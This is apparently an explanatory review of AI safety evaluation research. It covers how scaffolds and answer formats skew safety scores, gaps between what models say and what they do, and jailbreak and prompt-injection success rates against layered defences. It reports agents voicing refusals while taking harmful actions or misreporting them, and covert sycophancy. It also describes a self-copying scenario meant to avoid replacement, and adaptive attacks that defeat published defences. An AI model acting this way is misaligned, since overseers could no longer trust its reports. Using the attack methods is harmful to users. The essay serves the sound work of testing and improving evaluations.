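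Gringras then built a version of the scaffold that gave every worker the options. In the first version of the paper (March 2026), this recovered 89% of the lost score for Opus 4.6 but only 40% for GPT-5.2, with two other models in between. The missing options therefore caused most of the apparent loss of safety in three of these four models. More than half of GPT-5.2's loss remained, so splitting the task probably caused some of it.

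The next experiment tested the format directly by having five models answer 220 items both as multiple-choice questions and as open-ended ones. Open-ended scores were 19.6 points higher on sycophancy and 4.8 points higher on social bias. They were 9.2 points lower on MMLU, a test of general knowledge used for comparison, and about the same on factual questions about AI. In the March version, the gap for social bias was 16.2 points, so the size of this effect has proved unstable.

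The scoring objection applies strongly here because a program extracted the letter from each multiple-choice answer, whereas a language model judged the open-ended ones. According to the informal account, a lenient judge would have raised all the open-ended scores, including those on the two comparison tests. That counts against general leniency, but a judge could be lenient about bias and strict about facts. The safer reading is the one in the October revision, that the gaps measure the whole protocol and not a change in the model's underlying safety. The choice of scorer can affect results more than the format does. In the March version, map-reduce raised the refusal of harmless requests by 32.1 points under a keyword rule, but by 1.2 points under a language-model judge.

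The March version also concluded that scaffolds have almost no effect once the answer format is fixed. In the relevant test, models gave 772 safe or correct answers out of 1,100 on multiple-choice items, both with and without a scaffold. But every worker in that scaffold received the complete question, whereas the original map-reduce scaffold split the question into parts. The test supports the claim that calling a model several times and combining the answers does little harm, but it doesn't measure the harm from splitting a question.

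Combined scores can also hide large effects on individual models. On the same sycophancy items, map-reduce lowered Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. The answer format also changed the ranking on this benchmark. GPT-5.2 ranked first when the questions were multiple-choice, and Opus 4.6 ranked first when they were open-ended. A developer could therefore support a claim that either of these two models is less sycophantic than the other by choosing the format.

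### A reliability estimate of zero

Gringras also asked whether averaging a model's scores over all four benchmarks and configurations gives a meaningful overall safety score. The measure was the generalisability coefficient,

G = σ²ₘ / (σ²ₘ + σ²ₑ).

Here σ²ₘ is the variance between models that persists across benchmarks and scaffolds. σ²ₑ is the variance in their averages from particular models doing unusually well or badly on particular benchmarks or scaffolds. If model A scores 90% on bias and 50% on sycophancy, and model B scores 50% and 90%, both average 70% and neither is consistently safer, so G is zero. If A beats B by the same amount on every benchmark and scaffold, G is 1.

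The March version reported G = 0.000. The estimate of σ²ₘ is the observed spread in the models' averages minus the spread that σ²ₑ alone would produce. It came out slightly negative, which is impossible for a variance, so Gringras set it to zero. According to the informal account, this meant that no composite safety score from these benchmarks could have any reliability.

The confidence interval never supported such a strong conclusion, since it ran from 0 to 0.752. Six models are very few for estimating a variance between models. Gringras calculated the interval by resampling the six models with replacement thousands of times and recalculating G each time. Some samples leave out the models that differ most from the rest, while others include one of them several times, so the estimate varies widely. The October revision gives G = 0.251 with an interval from 0 to 0.879, which covers everything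 from a useless composite to a very good one. Gringras still argues, reasonably, that nobody should decide whether to release a model on the basis of a composite this uncertain. The comparison of 53 models by Desai and colleagues is stronger evidence that safety benchmarks rank models inconsistently.

### Urgent requests to agents with tools

The rewording experiment covered only single replies in a chat. *Same Intent, Different Actions* (Kim, 2026) varied both the request and the surrounding software. The study adapted 52 harmful tasks into Korean and paired each with a harmless task on a related topic. One harmful task was to find private files on a computer and secretly send them elsewhere. Kim wrote every task in six forms: neutral, polite, indirect, citing a superior's authority, urgent, and offering to take responsibility for the consequences. Three sizes of the open-weight model Qwen3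 attempted each form three times without tools and three times with them. With tools, the model could make up to four calls in a simulated environment, and a run counted as unsafe if those calls broke a predefined safety rule.

Without tools, no model gave an unsafe response under any form. With tools, the rates of unsafe responses under the neutral and urgent forms were as follows.

| Model | Neutral | Urgent |
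|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.0% | 5.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 1.9% | 10.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 5.1% | 15.4% |

Urgency produced the highest violation rate of the six forms of request in all three models. A tester who used only neutral requests would have found no violations by Qwen3-8B, although each of the other five forms produced some.

Several features of the design make the cause hard to identify. In the runs without tools, a rule scored responses by looking for expressions of compliance and refusal, so the zeros are weaker evidence than they appear. In the runs with tools, the model also saw a label naming the form of the harmful request. The urgent form told the agent to leave procedural checks until later, so it changed the instructions as well as the tone.

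In a further experiment without that instruction, Kim compared urgent requests with neutral ones that had an opening of similar length. The rate was still higher for urgent requests in each model (7.7% against 2.6%, 5.1% against 1.9%, and 8.3% against 6.4%), but none of the differences was statistically significant. In each of the two smaller models, results differed on only three of the 52 tasks. This is therefore at best suggestive evidence that urgency itself makes these agents less safe.

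In the further experiment, Qwen3-32B broke a rule on 12 of the 52 tasks under the worst of the four forms, and on 21 under at least one form. Unlike Zhou and colleagues, Kim used a setting that makes replies vary, and did not run any single form as many times as all four combined. Across runs of the same urgent requests, Qwen3-32B's violation rate ranged from 5.8% to 11.5%. The model may have broken a rule on some of the nine extra tasks simply because it had more attempts at them.

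Framing had a much larger effect on harmless tasks. Qwen3-8B completed 11.5% of them when the request was neutral and 94.2% when the user offered to take responsibility. Qwen3-32B was the best of the three models on neutral requests, but Qwen3-8B was the best on average across the six forms of request. Testing only neutral requests would therefore have badly underestimated how often Qwen3-8B, the smallest model, carries out a task, which matters for safety when the task is harmful.

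The logs also contained failures that were not visible in the replies. In one run of the further experiment, Qwen3-8B replied that it could not carry out the request, but it had already opened a restricted file without the required approval.

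## What models say they would do and what they do

A tester who had read only that reply from Qwen3-8B would have recorded a refusal. Many safety findings are based only on replies, because asking a model what it would do takes much less work than building an environment where it can act.

A stated preference is what a model says it would choose, and a revealed preference is what it chooses when it has to act. The terms come from economics, where what people say they would pay often differs from what they pay. Applied to a model, "preference" means a stable tendency to choose one thing over another and does not imply that the model has feelings.

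Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young present one scenario as both a question and a task. In the question, the tester tells the model that it works inside an AI company, that the company will replace it tomorrow with a version that has had more safety training, and that it could secretly copy itself. The tester then asks whether it would. In the task, the model receives what a scaffold might pass on during a working day: colleagues arranging lunch, a fire-safety policy, a list of files, and a cheerful email announcing that a new version goes live tomorrow. Nobody mentions copying, so to make a copy, the model would have to work out what the email means for it, think of the idea and run the commands.

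### The argument against questionnaires

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young argue that the answer to the question is poor evidence about the task. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The inputs differ, because a questionnaire spells out what an agent has to notice for itself.
2. The possible actions differ. A questionnaire usually offers a few options, while an agent builds up its conduct from many small steps, each of which may look harmless, and adjusts as its environment responds.
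3. The answer is therefore informative only if the model processes the description as it would process the real situation, or if it can predict its own conduct there and reports the prediction honestly.
4. Current models do not reliably do either.
5. So a questionnaire cannot show that an agent is safe.

Anyone can check the first two premises by comparing a questionnaire with an agent's log, but only experiments can show whether the differences between them change what a model does. The fourth premise is entirely empirical. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young call their evidence preliminary and leave open whether questionnaire answers generalise to agents.

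They doubt that a model can predict its own behaviour, because its original training text was written before the model existed, so it contains no record of what the model does, and later training gives the model little reason to learn. They also doubt that models would report such predictions honestly, because training on human approval encourages them to say what people want to hear.

The third premise seems too strong. If the same training shapes both a model's answers and its actions, the answers could predict the actions without the model predicting its own behaviour. Psychologists often accept a questionnaire because its scores correlate with behaviour, even if they cannot fully explain why. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young object that merely asserting such a link explains nothing, but they would accept a questionnaire if someone had shown that its scores correlate with behaviour. The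 dispute is therefore largely about how strongly models' answers correlate with their actions.

### Self-descriptions compared with behaviour

Early tests of how models describe themselves used personality questionnaires written for humans, so a poor result could have meant that human traits describe models badly. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) uses 300 items written about habits typical of language models, such as refusing harmless requests and adding disclaimers. Each of 25 models answered every item 30 times. The answers grouped into five traits: responsiveness, deference, boldness, verbosity and guardedness, which includes refusing ambiguous requests.

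To measure behaviour, Contreras collected 2,500 replies to ordinary user prompts. A panel of 151 people rated 300 of the replies on the same five traits, and three language models rated all 2,500. The human and model ratings had an average correlation of 0.51 across the 25 models. The average correlation between self-descriptions and human ratings was only 0.09, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.18. Noise in the human ratings explains little of this low correlation, since a perfect questionnaire could still have reached a correlation between 0.55 and 0.78, depending on the trait.

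The correlation between models' self-descriptions and human ratings was highest for verbosity, at 0.40. For guardedness, the trait closest to a safety finding, it was −0.14, even though the human ratings were more reliable for guardedness than for any other trait. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but people rated it slightly more guarded than average. With only 25 models, the interval for guardedness runs from −0.49 to 0.16, so a weak positive relationship is still possible.

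None of these replies involved tools. Contreras found a large gap between what models said and what they did even in chat-only use, where Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young allow that a well-designed questionnaire might be valid. The difference between a chat model and an agent therefore can't be the only reason self-descriptions fail.

The questionnaire's apparent validity also depended on the choice of judge. On responsiveness, self-descriptions correlated at 0.53 with ratings by language models but only 0.18 with ratings by people. A tester who checked the questionnaire only against model judges would have concluded that it worked. The difference was barely statistically significant in a single test (p = 0.04), so the effect is not well established.

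*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) tested how well models predict their own behavior, using twelve model configurations and nine evaluations, including sycophancy, lying under pressure and policy violations by agents. Each evaluation had many conditions, and the model had to predict its rate of the behavior in each one. In the sycophancy test, the conditions were academic subjects, and the rate was how often the model abandoned a correct answer after a user objected. Llama-3.3-70B, given only a description of the test, predicted 0% for every subject.

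| Basis of the prediction | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model on itself, from a description of the situation | +0.04 |
| The model on itself, from its measured rates in other conditions | +0.19 |
| The model on itself, from the exact test items | +0.24 |
| The model on "capable AI agents in general", from the exact items | +0.28 |
| Average of other models' predictions about themselves, from the exact items | +0.35 |
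| Average of other models' measured behaviour | +0.53 |

The average of other models' self-descriptions predicted a model's behaviour better than its own self-description did, with correlations of +0.35 and +0.24. That comparison is somewhat unfair, because averaging cancels out some of the errors in individual models' answers. A fairer one compares each model's answers separately with every model's behaviour. The correlation was +0.27 with the model's own behaviour and +0.25 with other models' behaviour, so the answers contained almost no information specific to the model that gave them.

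This is not because all models behave alike. Only about 4% of the reliable variation between conditions was specific to one model on general-knowledge questions, but up to about 97% was on the tests of policy violations by agents. In the agent tests, though, the model saw only the opening situation, so its predictions may have been poor partly because a long interaction is hard to forecast.

Blandfort and Pawar also found a flattering bias on the six evaluations where a high rate of the tested behaviour is harmful, with models predicting rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. The experiments cannot fully show whether wrong self-predictions come from ignorance or misreporting. Larger models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, were not detectably better at describing themselves, although the data leave room for a small improvement. Training models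 on records of their own behaviour improved some narrow predictions but also changed the behaviour they were predicting.

### Refusing in words and acting with tools

A refusal in chat is real behaviour, but testers often also use it to predict what the model would do with tools. Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) tested that prediction in *Behavior Beyond Text* by writing 384 harmful requests in matched versions, with and without tools. The tools could transfer money, retrieve patient records or change a student's grade, and fixed rules flagged forbidden tool calls.

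Five open-weight models refused between 44% and 76% of the harmful requests in chat. When given tools, they made unsafe calls on between 10% (Command R 7B) and 52% (Qwen3-14B) of the requests each had refused. Command R's low figure is less reassuring than it looks because the model called a tool on only 11% of the harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe.

The tool versions also named the tools to use, so access to tools may not explain the whole difference. Chance may also have contributed, since each comparison used one run of each version and a model may refuse a borderline request only some of the time. The rate of unsafe calls also depended on the system prompt. With a neutral system prompt, Gemma 3 27B made unsafe calls on 25% of the requests it had refused in chat. A system prompt with safety reminders reduced this to 3%. For Qwen3-14B, the same change reduced the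 rate only from 63% to 39%.

A model's words and actions can conflict within a single response. In *Lumen-bench* (2026), a judge examined 16,822 cases in which a model made a substantive tool call. In 8.6% of them, the model voiced a refusal or an ethical objection while carrying out the harmful action. The share was about 50% for Llama-4-Scout and 1% for GPT-4.1. An audit of the text alone could count all of these cases as safe.

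A question that always gets the same answer can't be used to tell good conduct from bad. In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026), every model expressed strong commitment to compliance in 100% of runs, but 2.9% to 6.2% of runs broke that commitment under pressure. The statements were accurate most of the time, but they couldn't be used to predict which runs would fail or which model was most likely to fail.

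### Choosing a task and then doing it

In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) gave twenty models pairs of tasks and made them carry out the one they chose. Each model named its choice on the first line of its reply and then began the work. The options were a shorter and a longer version of the same task in one experiment, two questions to answer in another, and two pieces of professional work in a third.

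Models were more inclined to choose the shorter version when the task was tedious, such as sorting words, than when it was creative, such as inventing metaphors. They also avoided questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome. The effect was −310 points on the Elo scale, which chess players use to turn ratings into chances of winning. On that scale, a model would pick such a question only about 14% of the time over an otherwise similar one with a lower rating for unwelcome truths:

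1 / (1 + 10^(310/400)) ≈ 0.14.

Wang and colleagues call this covert sycophancy. A model that avoids telling users about their mistakes could be a safety problem, and a tester who scored only the answers it gave would miss the avoidance. The ratings came from language models, which often disagreed about how to label a question, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

The design follows experiments in economics, in which people have a reason to choose honestly because they must live with the result. It isn't clear that doing a tedious task leaves a model worse off, so this reasoning may not apply to models. But the choice does determine what the model does next, unlike the answer to a hypothetical question. Wang and colleagues did not separately ask the models what they would prefer in the abstract, so their results don't measure a gap between stated and revealed preferences.

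### How a forced choice affects the gap

Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, measured a gap between models' stated and "revealed" value rankings and found that its size depends heavily on the elicitation protocol. They obtained both rankings, covering 16 values such as privacy and truthfulness, from each of 24 models. The stated ranking came from abstract questions about which of two values should take priority. The "revealed" ranking came from 3,000 more detailed written dilemmas, in which each choice counted as a win for the values behind the chosen action. These choices had no consequences, so by the standard of Wang and colleagues both rankings are stated preferences.

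When models had to pick a side in both the abstract questions and the dilemmas, the correlation between the two rankings varied widely from model to model. The correlation generally rose when models could answer "equal" or "it depends" to the abstract questions and the researchers excluded those answers. For Llama-3.1-405B, it rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7. When models could also give neutral answers in the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many of them.

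An invented example shows how a forced choice can create disagreement. Suppose a model has a firm preference on four out of ten pairs of values and none on the other six. On the four, its abstract answers always match its choices in dilemmas. On the six, each forced answer is a coin toss, so the two methods agree on about three. They therefore agree on seven pairs out of ten, and the tester reports a 30% gap even though the model never went against a preference that it had. If s is the share of pairs on which the model has a firm preference, then

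expected agreement = s + (1 − s)/2.

If the model can answer "it depends" to the abstract questions, the six pairs drop out and agreement on the remaining four is 100%.

A forced choice can also hide disagreement. If the model picks the first option whenever it has no preference, and the tester lists the options in the same order both times, the two methods will agree on all ten pairs. The options may also leave out what the model would have done without them. A model that claims to put privacy first may choose to withhold a customer's file when the only alternative is to publish it. If it had a mailbox and no fixed options, the same model might forward the file to a colleague who has no right to see it.

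If a model answers "it depends" to almost all of the dilemmas, its ranking rests on the few it decided, and the order may be close to random. A correlation near zero is then weak evidence that the model contradicts itself. The rise to 0.7 suggests only that when Llama-3.1-405B states a firm priority, its choices in written dilemmas tend to follow it. Across the 24 models, between 48% and 100% of the abstract answers were neutral, so the higher correlations leave out about half of the comparisons or more.

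### Where stated values did predict behaviour

The strongest positive results come from *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, an AI Security Institute study by Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026). They asked five models to choose between 72 possible donation recipients, two at a time. In separate conversations, they asked which of two recipients a user should give money to. The rankings from the two sets of answers had correlations between 0.94 and 0.98. Models also refused more often to give advice about recipients they ranked low, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.83.

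The preferences had much less influence on how well the models performed. Slama and colleagues told models that a correct answer to a reading question would win money for a particular recipient. Two models were slightly more accurate for recipients they preferred, by less than one percentage point, while a third tended to be less accurate for them. They found no effect on tasks with tools, but they tested only ten recipients per model and could have missed a small effect.

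Other experiments give mixed results. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), a ranking fitted to some of a model's stated choices correctly predicted 94% of the rest, but using the preferences as incentives did not reliably improve the models' work. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compared models' real choices in economic games with predictions from their stated preferences. The most consistent discrepancy was in how much money the model itself received. But *Value Leakage* (2026) found that models' persistence in a task with tools depended on who would receive the resulting donation.

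In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) investigated when models' self-reports match their behaviour. They gave eleven models four behavioural tasks and two kinds of questionnaire. One asked about broad personality traits, such as caution, and the other about a specific intention, such as turning over cards carefully in a particular card game. For three of the tasks, answers to the specific questions had an average correlation of 0.40 with behaviour later in the same conversation, about as high as in studies of people. The best correlations for the broad traits were 0.06 to 0.07.

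When a model states an intention and then acts in the same conversation, it can still read what it said, so the researchers repeated the tests with the questionnaire and the task in separate conversations.

| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty about confidence | +0.67 | +0.53 |
| Sycophancy | +0.47 | −0.07 |
| Risk-taking in a card game | +0.22 | +0.12 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 |

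Across separate conversations, the relationship between what models said they would do and what they did kept most of its strength for honesty but disappeared for sycophancy. A model's sycophancy in one conversation was unrelated to its sycophancy in the other (−0.02), so hardly any questionnaire could have predicted it. For implicit bias, the relationship was stable but reversed, as models gave more stereotyped responses when they reported a stronger intention to avoid bias. Only two of the eleven models, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B, kept a clearly positive relationship overall across separate conversations.

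In the successful cases, the question closely matched the behaviour. Choosing a preferred charity is much like recommending one, and a question about a particular card game is closer to playing it than a question about caution in general. The behaviour also has to be fairly stable from one conversation to the next. Both conditions are hard to meet for an agent, because its actions are unlike questionnaire answers and depend on what happens during the task.

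A strong correlation between what a model says and what it does may not reflect self-knowledge. If most models favour the same charities, one model's stated ranking would predict another model's advice nearly as well as it predicts its own. Blandfort and Pawar point out that earlier studies of stated preferences did not make this comparison between models. A prediction based on what most models prefer may be enough for a tester who only wants to forecast behaviour, but it will miss whatever makes one model more dangerous than the others.

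## Red-teaming and jailbreaks as tests of a safety claim

A model that refuses a harmful request from an ordinary user may still comply when someone tries hard to get an answer. Red-teaming and jailbreaks test whether it does. An attack's success rate depends on the threat model, including what the attacker can vary and how many attempts the attacker gets.

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of jailbreak research, divide attacks into seven types by mechanism. For judging a safety claim, it is more useful to group them by what the attacker varies:

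- Rewording attacks change how a request looks, for instance by presenting it as fiction. Many need no feedback from the model.
- Multi-turn attacks build up to the request over a conversation, so no single message has to contain all of it.
- Repeated-attempt attacks send the same request, or trivial variants of it, until random variation in the replies produces a harmful one.
- Automated optimisation uses a program to propose inputs, score the responses and improve on the most promising inputs.
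- Human red-teamers can do any of these, and can also drop a failing approach for an entirely new one.

Most of the attacks in the survey need only black-box access, but Xu and colleagues found that many follow human-designed patterns and produce similar prompts. A large collection of known jailbreaks may therefore test far fewer ideas than its size suggests.

### Twelve defences against adaptive attackers

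A fixed attack set is a list of prompts, usually ones that worked on earlier models. It is easy to run and tests every model on the same prompts. However, developers can train against the list, and a model that resists every prompt on it may still fail against new ones. An adaptive attacker studies how the defence works and changes the attack after each failure.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked twelve published defences. Some were meant to stop jailbreaks and others to stop prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in material the model will read, such as an email. Most of the defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

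| Type of defence | Defence | Automated attack | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra text in the prompt | Spotlighting | Search | 99% |
| | Prompt Sandwiching | Search | 95% |
| | RPO | Reinforcement learning; gradients | 98%; 96% |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
| | StruQ | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
| | MetaSecAlign | Search | 96% |
| Separate filter | Protect AI | Search | 90% |
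| | PromptGuard | Search | 94% |
| | Model Armor | Search | 90% |
| | PIGuard | Search | 71% |
| Check that relies on a secret | Data Sentinel | Reinforcement learning | over 80% |
| | MELON | Search | 95% |

The search results for the prompt-based defences and the filters come from Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the MELON result comes from Llama-3.3-70B. The search succeeded against MELON 76% of the time when the attacker didn't know how the defence worked, and giving the attacker a full description raised that to 95%.

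Each automated attack repeatedly proposes inputs, scores them, selects the best and updates its method. In the reinforcement-learning attack, a language model had five rounds to improve each input, in 32 separate sessions, and training then adjusted its weights to make high-scoring inputs more likely. In the search attack, one model rewrote promising earlier inputs and another graded the results, using up to 800 queries per scenario. Nasr and colleagues used the gradient method on only one defence because they consider current versions unreliable. They chose the attack they expected to work on each defence, so the table does not show which method is best in general.

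The gap between the original rates and the new ones probably comes partly from extra attempts, not only from adaptation. A fixed attack typically gets one try at each scenario, while the search counts as successful if any of its 800 queries works. The median number of queries before the first success was between 13 and 110, depending on the model and defence.

Some of the defences may still have helped. On GPT-5 Mini, the search succeeded in 75% of scenarios without a defence and 47% with Spotlighting, which marks untrusted material so the model can tell it apart from the user's instructions. That drop is hard to reconcile with the paper's conclusion that prompt-based defences add no robustness, although single runs of the search vary a lot. PIGuard lowered the rate to 49%, but also cut the share of ordinary tasks the model completed from 72% to 54%.

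### What human testers added

Eight of the twelve defences also faced human attackers in an online competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Nasr and colleagues compared the participants with the search on 29 scenarios, each a combination of a task, a model and a defence. Participants collectively succeeded in all 29 scenarios, while the search succeeded in 69%.

This comparison favours the humans, because many people could try each scenario while the search had a single run. Only three participants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of the three succeeded in 75% of the scenarios, and the search did better than the other two. The human advantage therefore seems to come largely from having many people with different ideas.

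The competition is a much less reliable measure of how much a defence helps. On one task, 9.3% of submissions against Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded without a defence and 23.8% succeeded with PromptGuard. PromptGuard only blocks inputs, so it is unlikely to have made the model easier to attack. More likely, the two versions of the task drew different people, or participants reused prompts that had already worked.

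Defences that withstand automated single-turn attacks can still fail when people attack them over several turns of conversation. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024), human testers succeeded on more than 70% of a standard set of harmful requests, against defences with reported attack success rates in the single digits under automated single-turn attacks. The resulting dataset contains 537 jailbreaks, with an average of between five and six prompts each. The comparison changed both the type of attacker and the number of turns, so it cannot separate their effects.

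Single-turn and multi-turn tests can still give different results for a current model. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single-turn harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models, but did about as well as Mythos 5 in multi-turn tests.

### Current models and layered defences

In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) used an uncensored open-weight model to attack three recent Anthropic models with 7,826 harmful requests. An attack counted as successful only if at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, rated the response as harmful.

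| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed disguises | 0.17% | 0.04% | not run |
| One persuasive rewording | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Repeated refinement of a prompt | 7.66% | 4.70% (partial run) | not run |
| Tree search over many prompts | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |

The first row counts each of the six disguises per request as a separate attempt. Even if every success was on a different request, the disguises worked on at most 1.0% of requests for Opus 4.8 and 0.2% for Fable 5. A tester who used only the fixed attacks would have missed most of the requests that the tree search could get the models to answer.

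Attacks succeeded most often against the newest model, Fable 5.1, for both attack types that all three models faced. But Franco used a newer attacker model against it, which may explain some of the difference. Fable 5's advantage over Opus 4.8 under tree search came mostly from not replying to many prompts. Among prompts that got a reply, the attack success rates were 9.7% for Fable 5 and 10.1% for Opus 4.8. A missing reply counts as a successful defence if the claim is about the deployed system, but a claim about how the model handles the prompts it answers should use the rates among those prompts.

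Developers now often use layered defences, combining refusal training with input and output filters and sometimes monitoring of the model's reasoning. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research nonprofit FAR.AI tested these defences with a toolkit that combines known jailbreak techniques. It estimated what an attacker would spend to find a "universal" jailbreak, one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks. FAR.AI found universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at an estimated cost of under $300 each. It found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimates that finding one with its toolkit would cost more than $14,000.

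Fable 5 withstood every attack in one study and failed on 5% of requests in the other. The results are compatible because FAR.AI looked for a single method that works on most requests in a few very dangerous domains, while Franco counted isolated successes across ten broad categories of harm. According to *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by FAR.AI, developers also concentrate their defences on certain requests, so a model can resist attempts to get help with weapons and still produce abusive text quite easily.

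Automated attacks on layered defences sometimes do better than human ones. Constitutional Classifiers, Anthropic's defence system, had withstood more than 3,700 hours of human red-teaming with only one fully successful attack. The UK's AI Security Institute then developed an automated attack that defeated it using only information about which inputs the system had blocked. The institute has found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested, but the effort required varies. For some kinds of request, the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart differed by a factor of 40.

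Agents face prompt injections as well as direct requests. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. To succeed in most scenarios, an attack had to cause a harmful action and leave no sign of it in the agent's final reply. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates ranging from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The organisers planned to repeat the competition with new scenarios because fixed tests go out of date quickly. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), they had held further rounds up to August 2026.

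### How the number of attempts changes the rate

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in N attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^N, so a 1% rate becomes 63% over 100 attempts. But real attempts are rarely independent in this sense, mainly because some requests are much easier to get answered than others. The table shows three invented sets of requests, each with an average success rate of 1% on the first attempt.

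| Attempts per request | Every request has a 1% chance | Chances vary widely | 2% of requests have a 50% chance, the rest none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 10% | 7% | 2% |
| 100 | 63% | 22% | 2% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 37% | 2% |

A tester who tried each request once could not tell these sets apart. Unless the attacker learns from earlier attempts, the simple formula gives the highest possible overall success rate for a given average success rate per attempt. If some requests succeed more easily than others, the overall rate is lower because more of the repeated attempts go to requests that would have succeeded anyway.

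The middle column uses a Beta distribution, a flexible curve for describing how probabilities vary, with α = 0.1 and β = 9.9. Feng and colleagues use the same kind of curve for their forecasts. When the number of attempts N is large, the share of requests that never succeed falls roughly in proportion to N^(−α), so with α = 0.1, ten times as many attempts reduce that share by only about a fifth.

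VentureBeat, citing Anthropic's February 2026 system card, reported that a single prompt injection attempt against Claude Opus 4.6 in a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. After 200 attempts, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. If attempts were independent and all scenarios equally hard, the chance of at least one success without safeguards would have been 86% after ten attempts and nearly 100% after 200. The success rate in a restricted coding environment was zero.

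An attacker's chance of success also depends on how many attempts share a wording. Suppose one rewording in ten gets a harmful reply half the time and the others never do. An attacker who picks one rewording and draws 100 replies has about a 10% chance of success, while one who draws a single reply to each of 100 rewordings has a 99% chance. *Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) therefore models the number of rewordings and the number of replies to each separately. In tests on small open-weight models, Biroli also found that success did not follow the fixed power law that Feng and colleagues derive, so forecasts far beyond the tested number of attempts depend on which curve is right.

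Adaptive attackers can succeed more often than the simple formula predicts because they learn from each failure, but the gains may come early. In Franco's tests, most successes came within the first one or two refinements. Luo and Gowda (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection*, found that about three replies per prompt revealed most of the harmful behaviour they observed in small models. They drew at most five replies per prompt, so the result is weak evidence about an attacker who makes hundreds of attempts.

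Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, sent 50 unaltered harmful requests to Llama 2 7B, an old and small model, 100 times each. According to a judge that checked for specific and convincing answers, none of the requests succeeded on a single attempt, but half succeeded at least once in 100 attempts. Manual inspection put that share at about 42%. A rule that looked only for refusal phrases counted all 50 as successes, partly because some replies were incoherent. Repeating a request, like trying several wordings, creates more chances for judging errors as well as real failures. Over 100 attempts, a judge that mistakes 1% of safe replies for successes could make most requests that received only safe replies look like successes.

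Changing the number of attempts can reverse a comparison between two attacks. Nguyen and colleagues found that an attack based on repeated rewriting beat one based on nested fiction by 64% to 32% on the model Vicuna. When they limited both to five responses per request, the fiction attack won by 66% to 16%. The limit also cut the rewriting attack from five starting points to one, so the number of responses may not explain the whole reversal.

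### Worst-case attacks and ordinary users

Few people spend hours trying to break a model, so a 90% success rate under attack is almost useless for predicting what most users will experience. Test conditions can also make attacks easier than they would be in real life. In the prompt-injection competition, participants could read the conversation the agent was working on and knew which action they had to trigger. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe their results as an upper bound on vulnerability to single-turn attacks, not as an estimate of how often real attacks happen.

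The reply is that attacks test a different claim, that the safeguards stop people who try to get past them. An average over all users is irrelevant to that claim because one person who gets help with a weapon could do great harm. Attackers can also move to a weaker model when one refuses them.

This reply is convincing as long as the tester keeps to the claim about attackers. Franco goes further, arguing that with millions of interactions a day, success rates like those in the study would mean a steady stream of harmful outputs. That follows only if enough of those interactions are attacks of this kind, and the study did not measure how many are.

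Attackers and ordinary users are not always easy to separate. In a prompt injection, the ordinary user is the victim, and the user's risk depends on how often malicious instructions appear in emails and web pages and how often they work. Asking a question again takes no skill, so ordinary users can do it too. A single refusal is therefore weak evidence that the model will keep refusing a user who is merely persistent.

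### What a low or high rate justifies

A low attack success rate on a fixed set of prompts shows that the model resists those prompts. It is evidence for a defence only if the same prompts succeed without that defence. In the tests by Nasr and colleagues, the fixed attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, with or without a defence, so its 0% success rate was not evidence that any of the defences worked.

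A low success rate under adaptive attack supports the stronger claim that attackers with a stated level of access, skill and budget rarely succeed. Even so, Nasr and colleagues argue that an evaluation can at most "fail to prove that the defense is broken". FAR.AI likewise says that its $14,000 figure is not a certificate of safety. It adds that on some models an expert using the same tools found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks. The claim also needs a date, since a new method can defeat a defence that has survived thousands of hours of testing.

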